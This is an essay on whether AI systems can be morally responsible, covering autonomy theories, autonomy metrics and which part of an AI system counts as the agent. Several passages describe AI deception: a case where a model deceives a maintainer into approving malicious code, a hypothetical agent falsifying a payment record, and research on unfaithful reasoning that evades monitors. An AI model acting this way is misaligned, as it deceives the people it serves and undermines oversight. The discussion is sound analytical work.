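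The second step is the most controversial. Many parents could not stop loving their children, yet few people think this makes them less responsible for what they do out of love. So how an agent acquired a goal must matter too, and Hakli and Mäkelä think being engineered is closer to being brainwashed than to growing up. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, similarly compares machines to people under covert manipulation, because designers fix the machines' beliefs and desires.

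In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots, as products of engineering, cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. They also argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, robots cannot be partially responsible either. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, a machine might have many of the capacities of a moral agent without being even partially responsible for what it does.

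### Ann and Beth

The comparison with brainwashing comes from a 1995 story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has worked out over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it.

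Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since they now have the same psychology in every relevant respect, he infers that the difference must lie in their pasts.

Fischer and Ravizza also think that history matters. On their account, a person's way of making decisions must be both responsive to reasons and her own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which means coming to see, on the basis of evidence, that her choices affect the world and that she is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Beth has not taken responsibility for the way of making decisions that the brainwashers gave her.

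Harry Frankfurt disagreed. On his view, people are responsible for what they do if they identify wholeheartedly with the desires that move them and those desires fit with the rest of their psychology, however they came to have them. Beth meets this standard, so if she now neglects her friends, she is as responsible as Ann would be. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because the dean had Beth made into exactly the person he wanted. Frankfurt replies that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that responsibility depends on the kind of person who results. If he is right, a robot could govern itself with goals that engineers chose for it. But it would need attitudes towards those goals, and the controller in the chemical plant has no such attitudes.

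Even if Frankfurt is wrong, we may not learn much about robots from Beth's case. Philosophers who think that history matters often say that manipulators bypass a person's capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain her values, as *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* explains. A newly built robot has no such capacities to bypass and no earlier values to erase. However, Mele wrote in his 1995 book that a devil could create an agent with compelled goals already in place, and Hakli and Mäkelä rely on this passage.

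But Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, now defends a narrower condition. It excludes people if manipulators suddenly replaced, without their consent, long-standing values for which they were responsible. A new machine has no such past, so the condition does not exclude it. Mele says he is agnostic about whether an agent that came into existence fully formed could be responsible for its first action. His example is Athena, who appears by magic with a full set of values but can shed any of them. He thinks that, if she is possible, she may hold her values autonomously from the start. Retraining a model with settled values would be closer to what the dean did to Beth, but only if the model had been responsible for those values.

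Fischer is more definite. According to *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023), Fischer thinks that if neuroscientists programmed a man at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, he could be responsible for acting selfishly, because that way of reasoning could still be his own. So two of the best-known defenders of historical conditions do not clearly support Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion about machines.

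### Genes, parents and engineers

A standard reply to Hakli and Mäkelä is that people do not choose their starting goals either. They evolved to like sugar and fear danger, and they got many other goals from parents and teachers.

Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside influences might fully determine a person's character, but they think the kind of influence matters. They imagine a tyrannical soldier's son who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uncomfortable with the killing, questions his aims, and ends up as a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot doing the same.

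The story shows that a bad upbringing need not permanently fix a person's values. But the son needed some concern, perhaps a horror of suffering, that was strong enough to turn him against his other values, and he did not choose it. A robot might likewise give up most of what it had learned while keeping one basic goal. If that goal disqualifies the robot, Hakli and Mäkelä have to explain why the son's most basic concerns do not disqualify him. They cannot simply say that engineers are agents and evolution is not, because they follow Mele in thinking that compulsion does not need an agent behind it.

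Gudmunsen makes a related complaint, that Hakli and Mäkelä show autonomy could be compatible with determinism, but their critics want to know what separates a designed agent's history from an ordinary human one. Gudmunsen's answer is that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of it. A causal source, an idea from the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, is the earlier factor on which an action depends most reliably across a range of circumstances. If a woman decides to go home, she will usually get there even if she misses her train, and if she decides not to, she will stay where she is. Her decision is therefore the source of the trip. A friend's suggestion may have been one of the causes, but she might well have gone without it.

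By this standard, most people are autonomous. Parents may be the source of some of their children's habits and tastes, but not of most of what the children do as adults. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth would probably not meet the standard. Gudmunsen also thinks that evolution protects people from manipulation, because a manipulator has to overcome the victim's evolved drives as well as her reasoning. Almost no artificial agent has this protection.

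Gudmunsen's condition has the odd consequence that only agents can take away someone's autonomy. If a freak electrical field, rather than the dean, had turned Beth into a copy of Ann, Gudmunsen would call her autonomous, although her new values would be the same and she would have had no more say in the change. Gudmunsen accepts this and points out that people can be responsible for what they do despite bad luck in where and when they were born. Frankfurt and Watson saw no relevant difference between manipulation and natural causes, and this pair of cases makes it harder to identify one.

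### Training by reward

Gudmunsen concludes that no current machine-learning system is autonomous, because its developers decide what it is for, how it can learn and what counts as success. Programs that evolve can lack autonomy for the same reason. In Avida, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and mutate, researchers added the ability to help relatives to the list of possible mutations. The programs that helped their relatives did better than those that helped everyone, but the researchers had set up the world to find out whether this would happen.

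Parents also train by reward, with praise, attention and pocket money. They have much less control than developers, who can score millions of a model's answers, discard a version that turns out badly, and start again from a saved copy. Mele notes that even children who are too young to be morally responsible learn from the consequences of what they do, which gives them some control over the values they end up with. A model trained by reinforcement learning also learns from the results of its own attempts, though it is unclear how much it can influence the process. These are differences of degree, and they could be quite small for a child raised in a strict enough cult.

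If there is a difference in kind, it probably lies in what the learner is like before training or upbringing. A baby arrives with drives that no parent chose, while a neural network usually starts as a set of random numbers. A language model is a less clear case, because by the time its developers start to train it by reward, it has already learned habits of speech and argument from an enormous amount of human writing. The developers did not write these habits into the model, but they have to work with or against them, as parents do with a child's temperament. However, people wrote the text and the developers selected it, so the text is a poor match for the natural forces that Gudmunsen has in mind.

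Gudmunsen's condition also allows an agent to lack autonomy over a few actions and still be responsible for the rest, though the agent is not responsible in general if other agents are the source of a large enough share of its actions. In principle, a developer could be the source of a model's politeness but not of its deception. Researchers could test whether the developer was the source of the deception in the Mythos 5 case by training versions of a model with different rewards. If only some rewards led to deception, the developer's choice of reward would be a good candidate for the source. If nearly all of them did, the source would more likely be something else, perhaps the written material or the fact that deception is useful for many goals.

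Gudmunsen thinks the most promising way to make an autonomous machine is to let it evolve in a simulated world with its own physics, a varied and changing environment, and no task to complete. The designers would have to interfere as little as possible. Even generating 10,000 worlds and picking the ones most likely to produce brains might undermine the autonomy of whatever evolved there, so Gudmunsen recommends choosing at random. A later paper, *Designing responsible agents* (2025), argues, more permissively, that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility.

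### Reflexive autonomy

One criterion from international relations theory is reflexive autonomy. A machine has it if it can evaluate and revise the code and algorithms its programmers gave it, and can genuinely choose to act otherwise for its own reasons. Where its goals came from matters less than whether it can do this. Until it can, its plans and preferences still belong to the people who built and operate it. An agent can have this autonomy even under outside pressure. If someone holds a gun to a soldier's head and makes her shoot a civilian, we might excuse her, but she still has the capacity to govern herself.

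The Phalanx, a weapon that defends warships, can find, track, and fire at a target, then check whether the target is destroyed, all without human help. But it only reacts to what its radar detects and cannot reconsider its purpose. A similar argument holds that current AI systems also lack reflexive autonomy, because they pursue goals that people set and their algorithms preserve their makers' norms from one moment, which the systems do not question or revise for themselves. On this view, companies can have reflexive autonomy because they can review their past conduct and rewrite their own rules.

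The reference to code is best read as a requirement that the machine can revise its goals because it sees a reason to. People cannot rewrite their own neurons, and a program that edited its own code only to run faster would not be governing itself in any interesting sense. Read this way, the criterion is close to Dworkin's definition, and whether a given system fails it is an empirical question. The argument about static algorithms is also weaker for a system that keeps a memory of its past work or continues to learn after release, though such a system could remember a correction without being able to question a goal.

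A machine with reflexive autonomy can revise its goals, so it can also choose to break moral rules. Anyone who wanted to build an ethical weapon therefore could not give it this kind of autonomy and also guarantee that it would obey the laws of war.

### What an assessor would have to observe

On Frankfurt's view, an assessor would look for a system that endorses the goals it acts on and whose goals fit together. The system's own report is weak evidence, because training can teach a model to say it endorses anything. A better test would be to offer the system a chance to change one of its goals, in several settings, and see whether its choices match what it says about that goal. To find reflexive autonomy, the assessor would need to see the system criticise a goal its developers gave it, replace that goal for a reason, and keep to the new one without being prompted. Hakli and Mäkelä would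 require the system to be able to give up even the goal that guided its learning, which they think no engineered robot could do.

On Fischer and Ravizza's view, an assessor would also need evidence about how the system came to see itself as responsible. A model may describe itself that way because it has read many people doing the same. The assessor would want to know whether it had formed this belief from evidence, for example by noticing the effects of its actions and how people responded to them. Mele doubts that the origin of the belief matters. He imagines Phil, a kind man who thinks that nobody is ever a fair target for praise or blame, until a surgeon implants the opposite belief overnight. The next day, Phil spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does, and few people would deny him credit.

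To apply Mele's own condition, an assessor would need a record of the system's earlier values, to show whether anyone had replaced values for which it was already responsible. Mele offers only a necessary condition, so a record showing no such replacement would not establish that the system governs itself. For Gudmunsen, the assessor would have to compare versions of the system produced by different design choices and find that those choices were not the source of most of what it did. On either view, two systems that were identical today could differ in whether they govern themselves. The assessor could not tell them apart by testing them and would need the training records, which usually belong to the developer.

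## How the autonomy of AI systems is measured

Engineers who measure the autonomy of AI systems nearly always mean operational autonomy, which they can observe from outside, without the training records that an assessor of self-governance might need. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the existing metrics and benchmarks and found that researchers share no standard definition of an AI agent and no standard set of methods for evaluating one. The same system can therefore get a high score from one team and a low score from another.

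### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action therefore has less autonomy than a program that can only do arithmetic but runs unsupervised in the background all day.

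"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines five levels by the role the user plays. In its running example, a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the agent has the same model and tools at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. |
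| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's part or take it over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for the user's views along the way. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action. |
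| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level of autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator needs a set of tasks, a pass mark, and a user on standby who records every contribution they make. The agent first works alone, and if it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. If it falls short, the user starts approving and rejecting actions, as at level 4, and the agent tries again. The user does more in each round until the agent passes. The evaluator then picks the level that best matches the user's records, so the level reflects the least user involvement with which the agent succeeds.

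The test doesn't measure quite what the definition describes. An agent may need its user because the developer made it stop and ask, or because it isn't good enough to finish alone. A careless agent that never asks its user anything and gets most of its tasks wrong is at level 5 by the definition, but it would fail the first round of the test and be rated lower. So a low result doesn't show that an agent will wait for permission.

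The main use Feng and colleagues propose for autonomy levels is an autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would send the agent to an outside body, such as a government agency, with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment. To support a certificate, the tests would have to give the agent chances to go ahead without asking, but the assisted evaluation mostly measures how much help the agent needs.

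Even an accurate certificate of an agent's autonomy level could be a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money entirely on its own with one that can do so only after a user clicks "approve". The first has a higher autonomy level, but if users click without much thought, the two are about equally risky.

### Success at each level of complexity

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measure autonomy by the most complex task that an agent can reliably complete without human help. They start from logs of everything an agent did, down to individual clicks. An automated procedure groups these actions into small steps that each have a purpose, such as changing the fonts of some titles, and then groups small steps into larger ones, such as redesigning a set of slides. The complexity of a step is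 the number of smallest steps it contains. If redesigning the slides involves changing the fonts and switching the colour theme, its complexity is 2.

The next thing to compute is the agent's success rate at each complexity k:

SR(k) = (1 / |Vₖ|) × Σ status(v), summed over every step v in Vₖ

Here Vₖ is the set of steps with complexity k, |Vₖ| is how many there are, and status(v) is 1 if step v succeeded and 0 if it failed. SR(k) is therefore just the share of steps of complexity k that succeeded. The evaluator chooses a required success rate H, such as 80%, and the agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which it reaches H:

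Autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}

Wang and colleagues applied this method to logs from benchmarks of agents' work. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had a complexity above 6, so the method provides little evidence about harder work in other fields. In software engineering, where there was far more data, success fell sharply as complexity rose. The researchers suggest that users split up tasks that are too complex. For example, an agent that can't reliably program a whole reinforcement-learning algorithm might manage one of its loops.

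Counting steps doesn't measure how much the steps depend on one another or whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Wang and colleagues left these factors out because they are hard to estimate from task descriptions. As a check, they had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels, and its judgment of which task was more complex matched theirs 82.6% of the time.

Taking the maximum can also produce a misleading score. An agent that fails most three-step tasks but completes the only two seven-step tasks in its log gets a score of 7. Wang and colleagues say that the agent should pass the threshold with statistical confidence, which would rule out such a small sample, but the formula doesn't include this requirement. Such uneven results could realistically occur, because Wang and colleagues found that agents had trouble finding information and coordinating with others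 particularly on simpler tasks.

### Capability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil give each system two ratings, one for what it can do and one for what the company lets it do. They compare this to an employee who could easily do a task alone but may still need a manager's approval.

The capability scale runs from C1 to C5. A C1 system, such as a pattern-recognition model, returns a result when someone calls it, and a C2 system gives advice. A C3 system can complete tasks that people define, while a C4 system can start from a goal and work out the tasks itself. A C5 system could run an entire operation.

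The permission scale has five levels, A1 to A5. At A1, people do the work and use the system for small parts of it. At A2, the system makes recommendations, but people carry them out. At A3, it acts under supervision, and its actions must be approved by a person, be reversible, or have some other limit on the damage they can do. At A4, people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps. At A5, they set only general policies.

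Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which limits its permission level, so a C4 system can have A4 at most. They then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, based on how much damage the system could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who would be accountable for it. If the risk is too high, they move down a level and assess the risk again. If it is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

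One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is a C4 system, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks at C3 but has only A2, because a bad choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well. The ratings apply to whole systems. Each component agent in the data-repair system was only C3, but the system reached C4 because a supervising program combined their work to pursue a larger goal.

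Much depends on how the reviewers judge the risk. Zheng and colleagues still plan to study how much such judgments vary between applications.

### One coding agent, three results

Suppose a payments company builds an agent to fix bugs in its software. The company sets the agent to wait for an engineer's approval before installing any fix that affects customers' accounts. The company tests the agent on 50 bugs in a copy of the payment system and chooses 80% for both T and H.

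In the first round of the assisted evaluation, the agent works alone and fixes 31 bugs, or 62%. It also writes correct fixes for 11 more, but these affect customers' accounts, and nobody is there to approve them. In the second round, an engineer approves all 11 without changing anything. The agent now fixes 42 bugs, or 84%, so it is at level 4.

For the second method, the company uses the logs of the first round, because only those record what the agent did alone. The last column shows what would have happened if the agent had not needed approval.

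| Complexity k | Steps in the log | Succeeded | SR(k) | SR(k) without the approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 198 | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 60 | 52 | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 36 | 30 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 20 | 13 | 65% | 85% |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 60% |

The agent's autonomy is 3, because that is the highest complexity at which it succeeds at least 80% of the time. That is a low score for an agent whose ordinary work involves tasks of up to six steps.

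For the third method, the reviewers rate the agent C4 because, when told only that some customers are paying twice, it can reproduce the fault, trace the cause, and write and test a fix. The reviewers then decide what the agent may do in the live system. They reject A4 because a bad fix could send money to the wrong accounts before anybody noticed, and A3 because busy engineers would approve some bad fixes and the company might never recover the money. They choose A2, under which the agent may suggest fixes but engineers have to install them.

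The agent is near the top of the first scale, scores low on the second, and has the second-lowest level of permission. If the company removed the approval rule and repeated the test, the agent would fix 42 bugs on its own. It would rise to level 5 on the first scale and from 3 to 5 on the second, although the model had not changed. Its capability would remain C4 and its permission in the live system A2.

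### Autonomy in use

Tests like these don't measure how much freedom people give agents in their everyday work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude models, many of them in the coding agent Claude Code. It measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the cause, along with users' growing trust and more ambitious projects.

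People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action in advance, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway.

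Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

For agents that other companies had built on Claude, the researchers could see only individual actions. They had Claude rate 998,481 of these actions for autonomy and risk on a scale from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings for similar actions. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, though this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

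More recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use agents. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

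OpenAI acknowledged that these success rates may partly reflect a change in which tasks the researchers chose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The researchers also handed over more work, and by October each was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

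### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced at the evaluation organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays experts to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for cases where it got a good score by cheating, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. One way to write such a curve is:

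p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person three hours.

The term "time horizon" is a little misleading because it refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, but its chance of success can vary widely from one such task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a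 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of leading models such as o3 at around 110 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. But Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the confidence interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

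Agents do much worse on the work companies give them than on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons at 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours on METR's tasks in early 2026. On real work inside AI companies later that year, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people it times are new to the project, so they work more slowly than an employee who knows it well. Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different kinds of work.

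### Delegation, competence and self-governance

All of these numbers measure either competence (what an agent can complete) or delegation (what people let it do), not whether the agent governs itself. In the payments example, removing one approval rule raised two of the scores but made the agent no better at questioning its goals. Anthropic's researchers gave routine system checks a high autonomy rating because an agent can do them with little or no human direction, but a thermostat also checks the temperature without human direction.

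An agent's score can fall when it appears to govern itself. Suppose a manager tells the coding agent to hide a new fee from customers, and it refuses because this would mislead them. Wang and colleagues' formula counts the refusal as a failed step, so an agent that obeyed would score better. Stopping to ask a question can also lower an agent's score on measures of how long it works alone. Anthropic describes Claude as limiting its own autonomy when it stops to ask, but adds in a footnote that asking is, in a sense, also a form of agency.

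In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use "agentic tool" to mean a system that pursues goals with some operational autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits. An agent could get the highest score on all of these measures of autonomy and still be an agentic tool.

The scores are better evidence about the people around the agent than about the agent itself. If the payments company had given the agent an A4 permission rating after the company's own reviewers warned about lost money, that rating would help show that the company was at fault.

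### Testing for moral reasons

Reasons-responsiveness is closer to what moral responsibility requires, and researchers can test for some of it. They would change only a morally relevant fact in a task and see whether the agent acts differently because of it.

For example, a tester could tell an agent to free up disk space by deleting old folders. One of the folders would contain spare copies of files in one version of the task and a hospital's only record of its patients' allergies in another. The instructions would not mention this, so the agent would have to look in the folder and recognize that the contents matter. The tester would record whether the agent deletes the folder, regardless of the reasons it gives, and would run each version many times because models don't always do the same thing.

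Suppose an agent keeps a folder in 3 of 50 runs when the folder holds spare copies and in 46 of 50 when it holds allergy records. The contents clearly affected the agent's behavior, but it may only have reacted to medical words. The tester therefore needs a third version, in which the folder is full of medical words but a note explains that the patients are invented and nobody needs the files. A fourth version could include a file that looks unimportant but is dangerous to delete, such as an unlabelled settings file that a clinic's drug pump reads every morning. An agent that responds to the danger itself should delete the invented records and keep the settings file.

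The agent might still be protecting the files only because its training penalised deleting things people wanted. To check, the tester could tell the agent that nobody will find out who deleted the folder, or offer it a higher score for clearing more space. The tester would also vary how bad the harm is and how hard it is to avoid, since Fischer and Ravizza require an understandable pattern of responses, not just one good decision. The agent must not be able to tell that the situation is a test.

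Passing the test would be good evidence that moral facts guide the agent's actions. It wouldn't satisfy Véliz, who thinks an agent needs feelings to act for a moral reason, and it wouldn't show that the agent's concern for patients was its own in the sense that Hakli and Mäkelä require.

### Telling moral reasoning from imitation

Most existing tests look at what language models write about moral problems. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew earlier that year between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model trained on a great deal of moral argument may be able to imitate it without having stable commitments.

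Competence includes noticing which facts matter. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports that models generally did better than non-experts on the short stories that researchers usually use to test moral reasoning. But in these stories the relevant facts are already picked out, whereas in real situations someone has to find them among many unimportant ones. The study therefore concludes that the stories may make models look much more skilled than they are.

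*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent papers have exaggerated LLMs' failings. In the study, leading models wrote marking guides for moral analyses of various cases, listing the considerations that a good analysis should cover. Their guides included 83–89% of the considerations in guides written by people. This is strong evidence that models know what is relevant to a moral problem when someone presents it as one, but weaker evidence that an agent clearing a disk would notice allergy records among the files, or that noticing them would stop it.

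Models' stated reasons do not always predict their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models by stage of moral development. Nearly all were at the highest stages, which appeal to general principles, regardless of model size. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in people. Some models also gave justifications that did not match the action they picked. Sophisticated moral language is therefore weak evidence of a model's moral competence.

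The reasoning that a model writes before it answers has a similar weakness. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a bias in a model's instructions and the model defended the biased answer without mentioning the bias. In other experiments, more capable models wrote reasoning that was less faithful to how they had reached their answers. Models trained to misbehave in narrow ways sometimes wrote harmless-sounding explanations that got past monitoring.

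Haas and colleagues recommend tests that would expose a model that only copies familiar patterns. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes pairs of dilemmas in which the answer that sounds most principled is wrong. A model that follows its own argument should still choose correctly, while one that has only learned to talk impressively should choose badly. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* suggests looking for structural conditions that any competent moral reasoner would meet. This avoids using people as the standard or first deciding which moral values a model should have.

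In smaller models, researchers can also trace how some internal representations cause others, but they can't yet confirm that a moral verdict depends on the considerations that ought to decide it. For now they mostly have to compare behaviour across carefully matched cases. In the Mythos 5 case, they could rerun the test in a simulation with two versions of the software maintainer, one a volunteer who would lose her position for approving the malicious code and the other an automated account with nobody behind it. If the model deceived both equally often, the harm to the volunteer probably had little effect on its behaviour.

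## Which part of an AI system would be the agent

If an AI system passed a test for moral reasons, it could still be unclear which part of it had passed. When a person lies, the same person can remember the lie the next day, apologise for it and lose a job over it. An AI system includes a trained model, the running copies of that model, the instructions and tools around them, and the company that assembled them. Blame, records and sanctions need a target that persists, but some of these parts last for years and others for minutes.

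*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects what an AI did to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identification sorts AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want thick identification to make deterrence possible, which they think could work on an AI whether or not it is conscious. Anyone who thinks a machine could be partly to blame also has to identify which machine.

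### One loss and six candidates

Suppose an accounting firm uses five copies of a language model, rented from a developer, to pay bills for small businesses. The firm instructs the copies to pay every invoice on the day it arrives, which earns a discount, but to check any new bank details with the supplier first. One afternoon a fraudster posing as a flour mill emails new bank details. The first copy enters them in the shared records as unchecked. The second prepares a payment of £40,000 from a bakery's account. The third, which has to approve the payment, finds that nobody has contacted the mill and that the mill's office has closed for the day. It writes in the records that the mill has confirmed the details, and the money goes out. The firm's software shuts down all five copies at midnight, as it does every night, and starts five new ones in the morning.

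If a human clerk had made that false entry, the bakery would blame the clerk. With an AI system, it could blame any of six things, partly because "copy" can mean either the model running on a particular machine or the model's work on one task, regardless of which machines run it.

| Candidate | Does it last? | Does it hold the goals behind the lie? | Can a response change what it does later? | Can the bakery or a court identify it? |
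|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Yes, until the developer withdraws it | Partly: it has general tendencies but not the same-day rule | Yes, but retraining affects every customer | Yes, by name and version |
| The model on one machine | The machine does, but the task may leave it | No: it runs many unrelated tasks | No | Only from the data centre's logs |
| The third copy's task | Until midnight | Yes | Only while it is running | Only from the firm's records |
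| The model with the firm's instructions, tools and records | Yes, though the firm can alter it | Yes | Yes, by changing any of its parts | Only with the firm's help |
| The team of five | Until midnight | It shares the goal of paying on time | Yes, if the firm makes the next team check its work | Only from the firm's records |
| The firm with its machines | Yes | Partly: it set the deadline but also required the check | Yes, through damages or new procedures | Yes, as a registered company |

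### The model and the machines it runs on

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects both the abstract model and the hardware as the thing we talk to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give the reasons in *Where is the Mind?*. A model is a mathematical function that stays the same throughout a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different settings that no single set of beliefs and desires explains what it does. One copy might falsify a record while another refuses to falsify one for a hospital. Hardware is an even weaker candidate, because one conversation may pass from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once.

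The model could still be the right thing to correct. If it made false entries under deadline pressure for many firms, the tendency would belong to the model, and the accounting firm's instructions would explain little of the behavior.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose a narrower version of this candidate, in which the mind is whatever part of the model produces a particular persona. Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Researchers have traced this to directions in the model's internal activity that they can turn up or down. A deceitful persona would persist after a conversation ended, and the developer could try to train it away. But no memory connects one of its appearances with the next, and it could believe contradictory things in two simultaneous conversations. Beckmann and Butlin find this strange but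 not impossible. The missing memory is a more serious problem for blame, since an agent we blame for a lie should normally have some way of knowing that it told one.

### One task

Beckmann and Butlin favour one of the candidates that other philosophers had proposed, the model's work on a single conversation. A model stores internal states for each token it reads or writes, and at later tokens it draws on those states as well as on the words. In Llama 3 70B, predicting what follows the 101st token involves 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. Some of the stored states work rather like intentions. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature representing "rabbit" became active before Claude had begun the line, and steered the words towards that ending.

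The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the model's unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for anything to persist. Beckmann and Butlin tested part of this on a smaller model that had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They altered only the states stored from the model's own earlier turns, without changing the transcript. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a language model. So at least in that model, more than the words carries over between turns, though this doesn't show that what persists is a mind.

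A provider may also switch models during a conversation. Suppose it had moved the third copy's task to a cheaper model a minute after the false entry. The new model would read the transcript and build its own internal states, perhaps with different plans. Chalmers would count one interlocutor throughout, because he ties it to the thread of the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin would count two minds in succession, and the second would not have told the lie in its transcript.

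The task is the best candidate for having held the intention to deceive, and the firm could bring it back after someone complains if it had saved the transcript. Running the same model on the transcript could rebuild nearly the same internal states, and the bakery could then question the restored task. How long this candidate persists therefore depends largely on how long the firm keeps its files. The firm could also restart the task ten times, and each copy would have the same claim to be the one that lied.

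### The model with its instructions and tools

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a history of interactions together with data, tools and the code that connects them, and the underlying model as infrastructure. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of blame, also divides an AI system into a model and an agent component.

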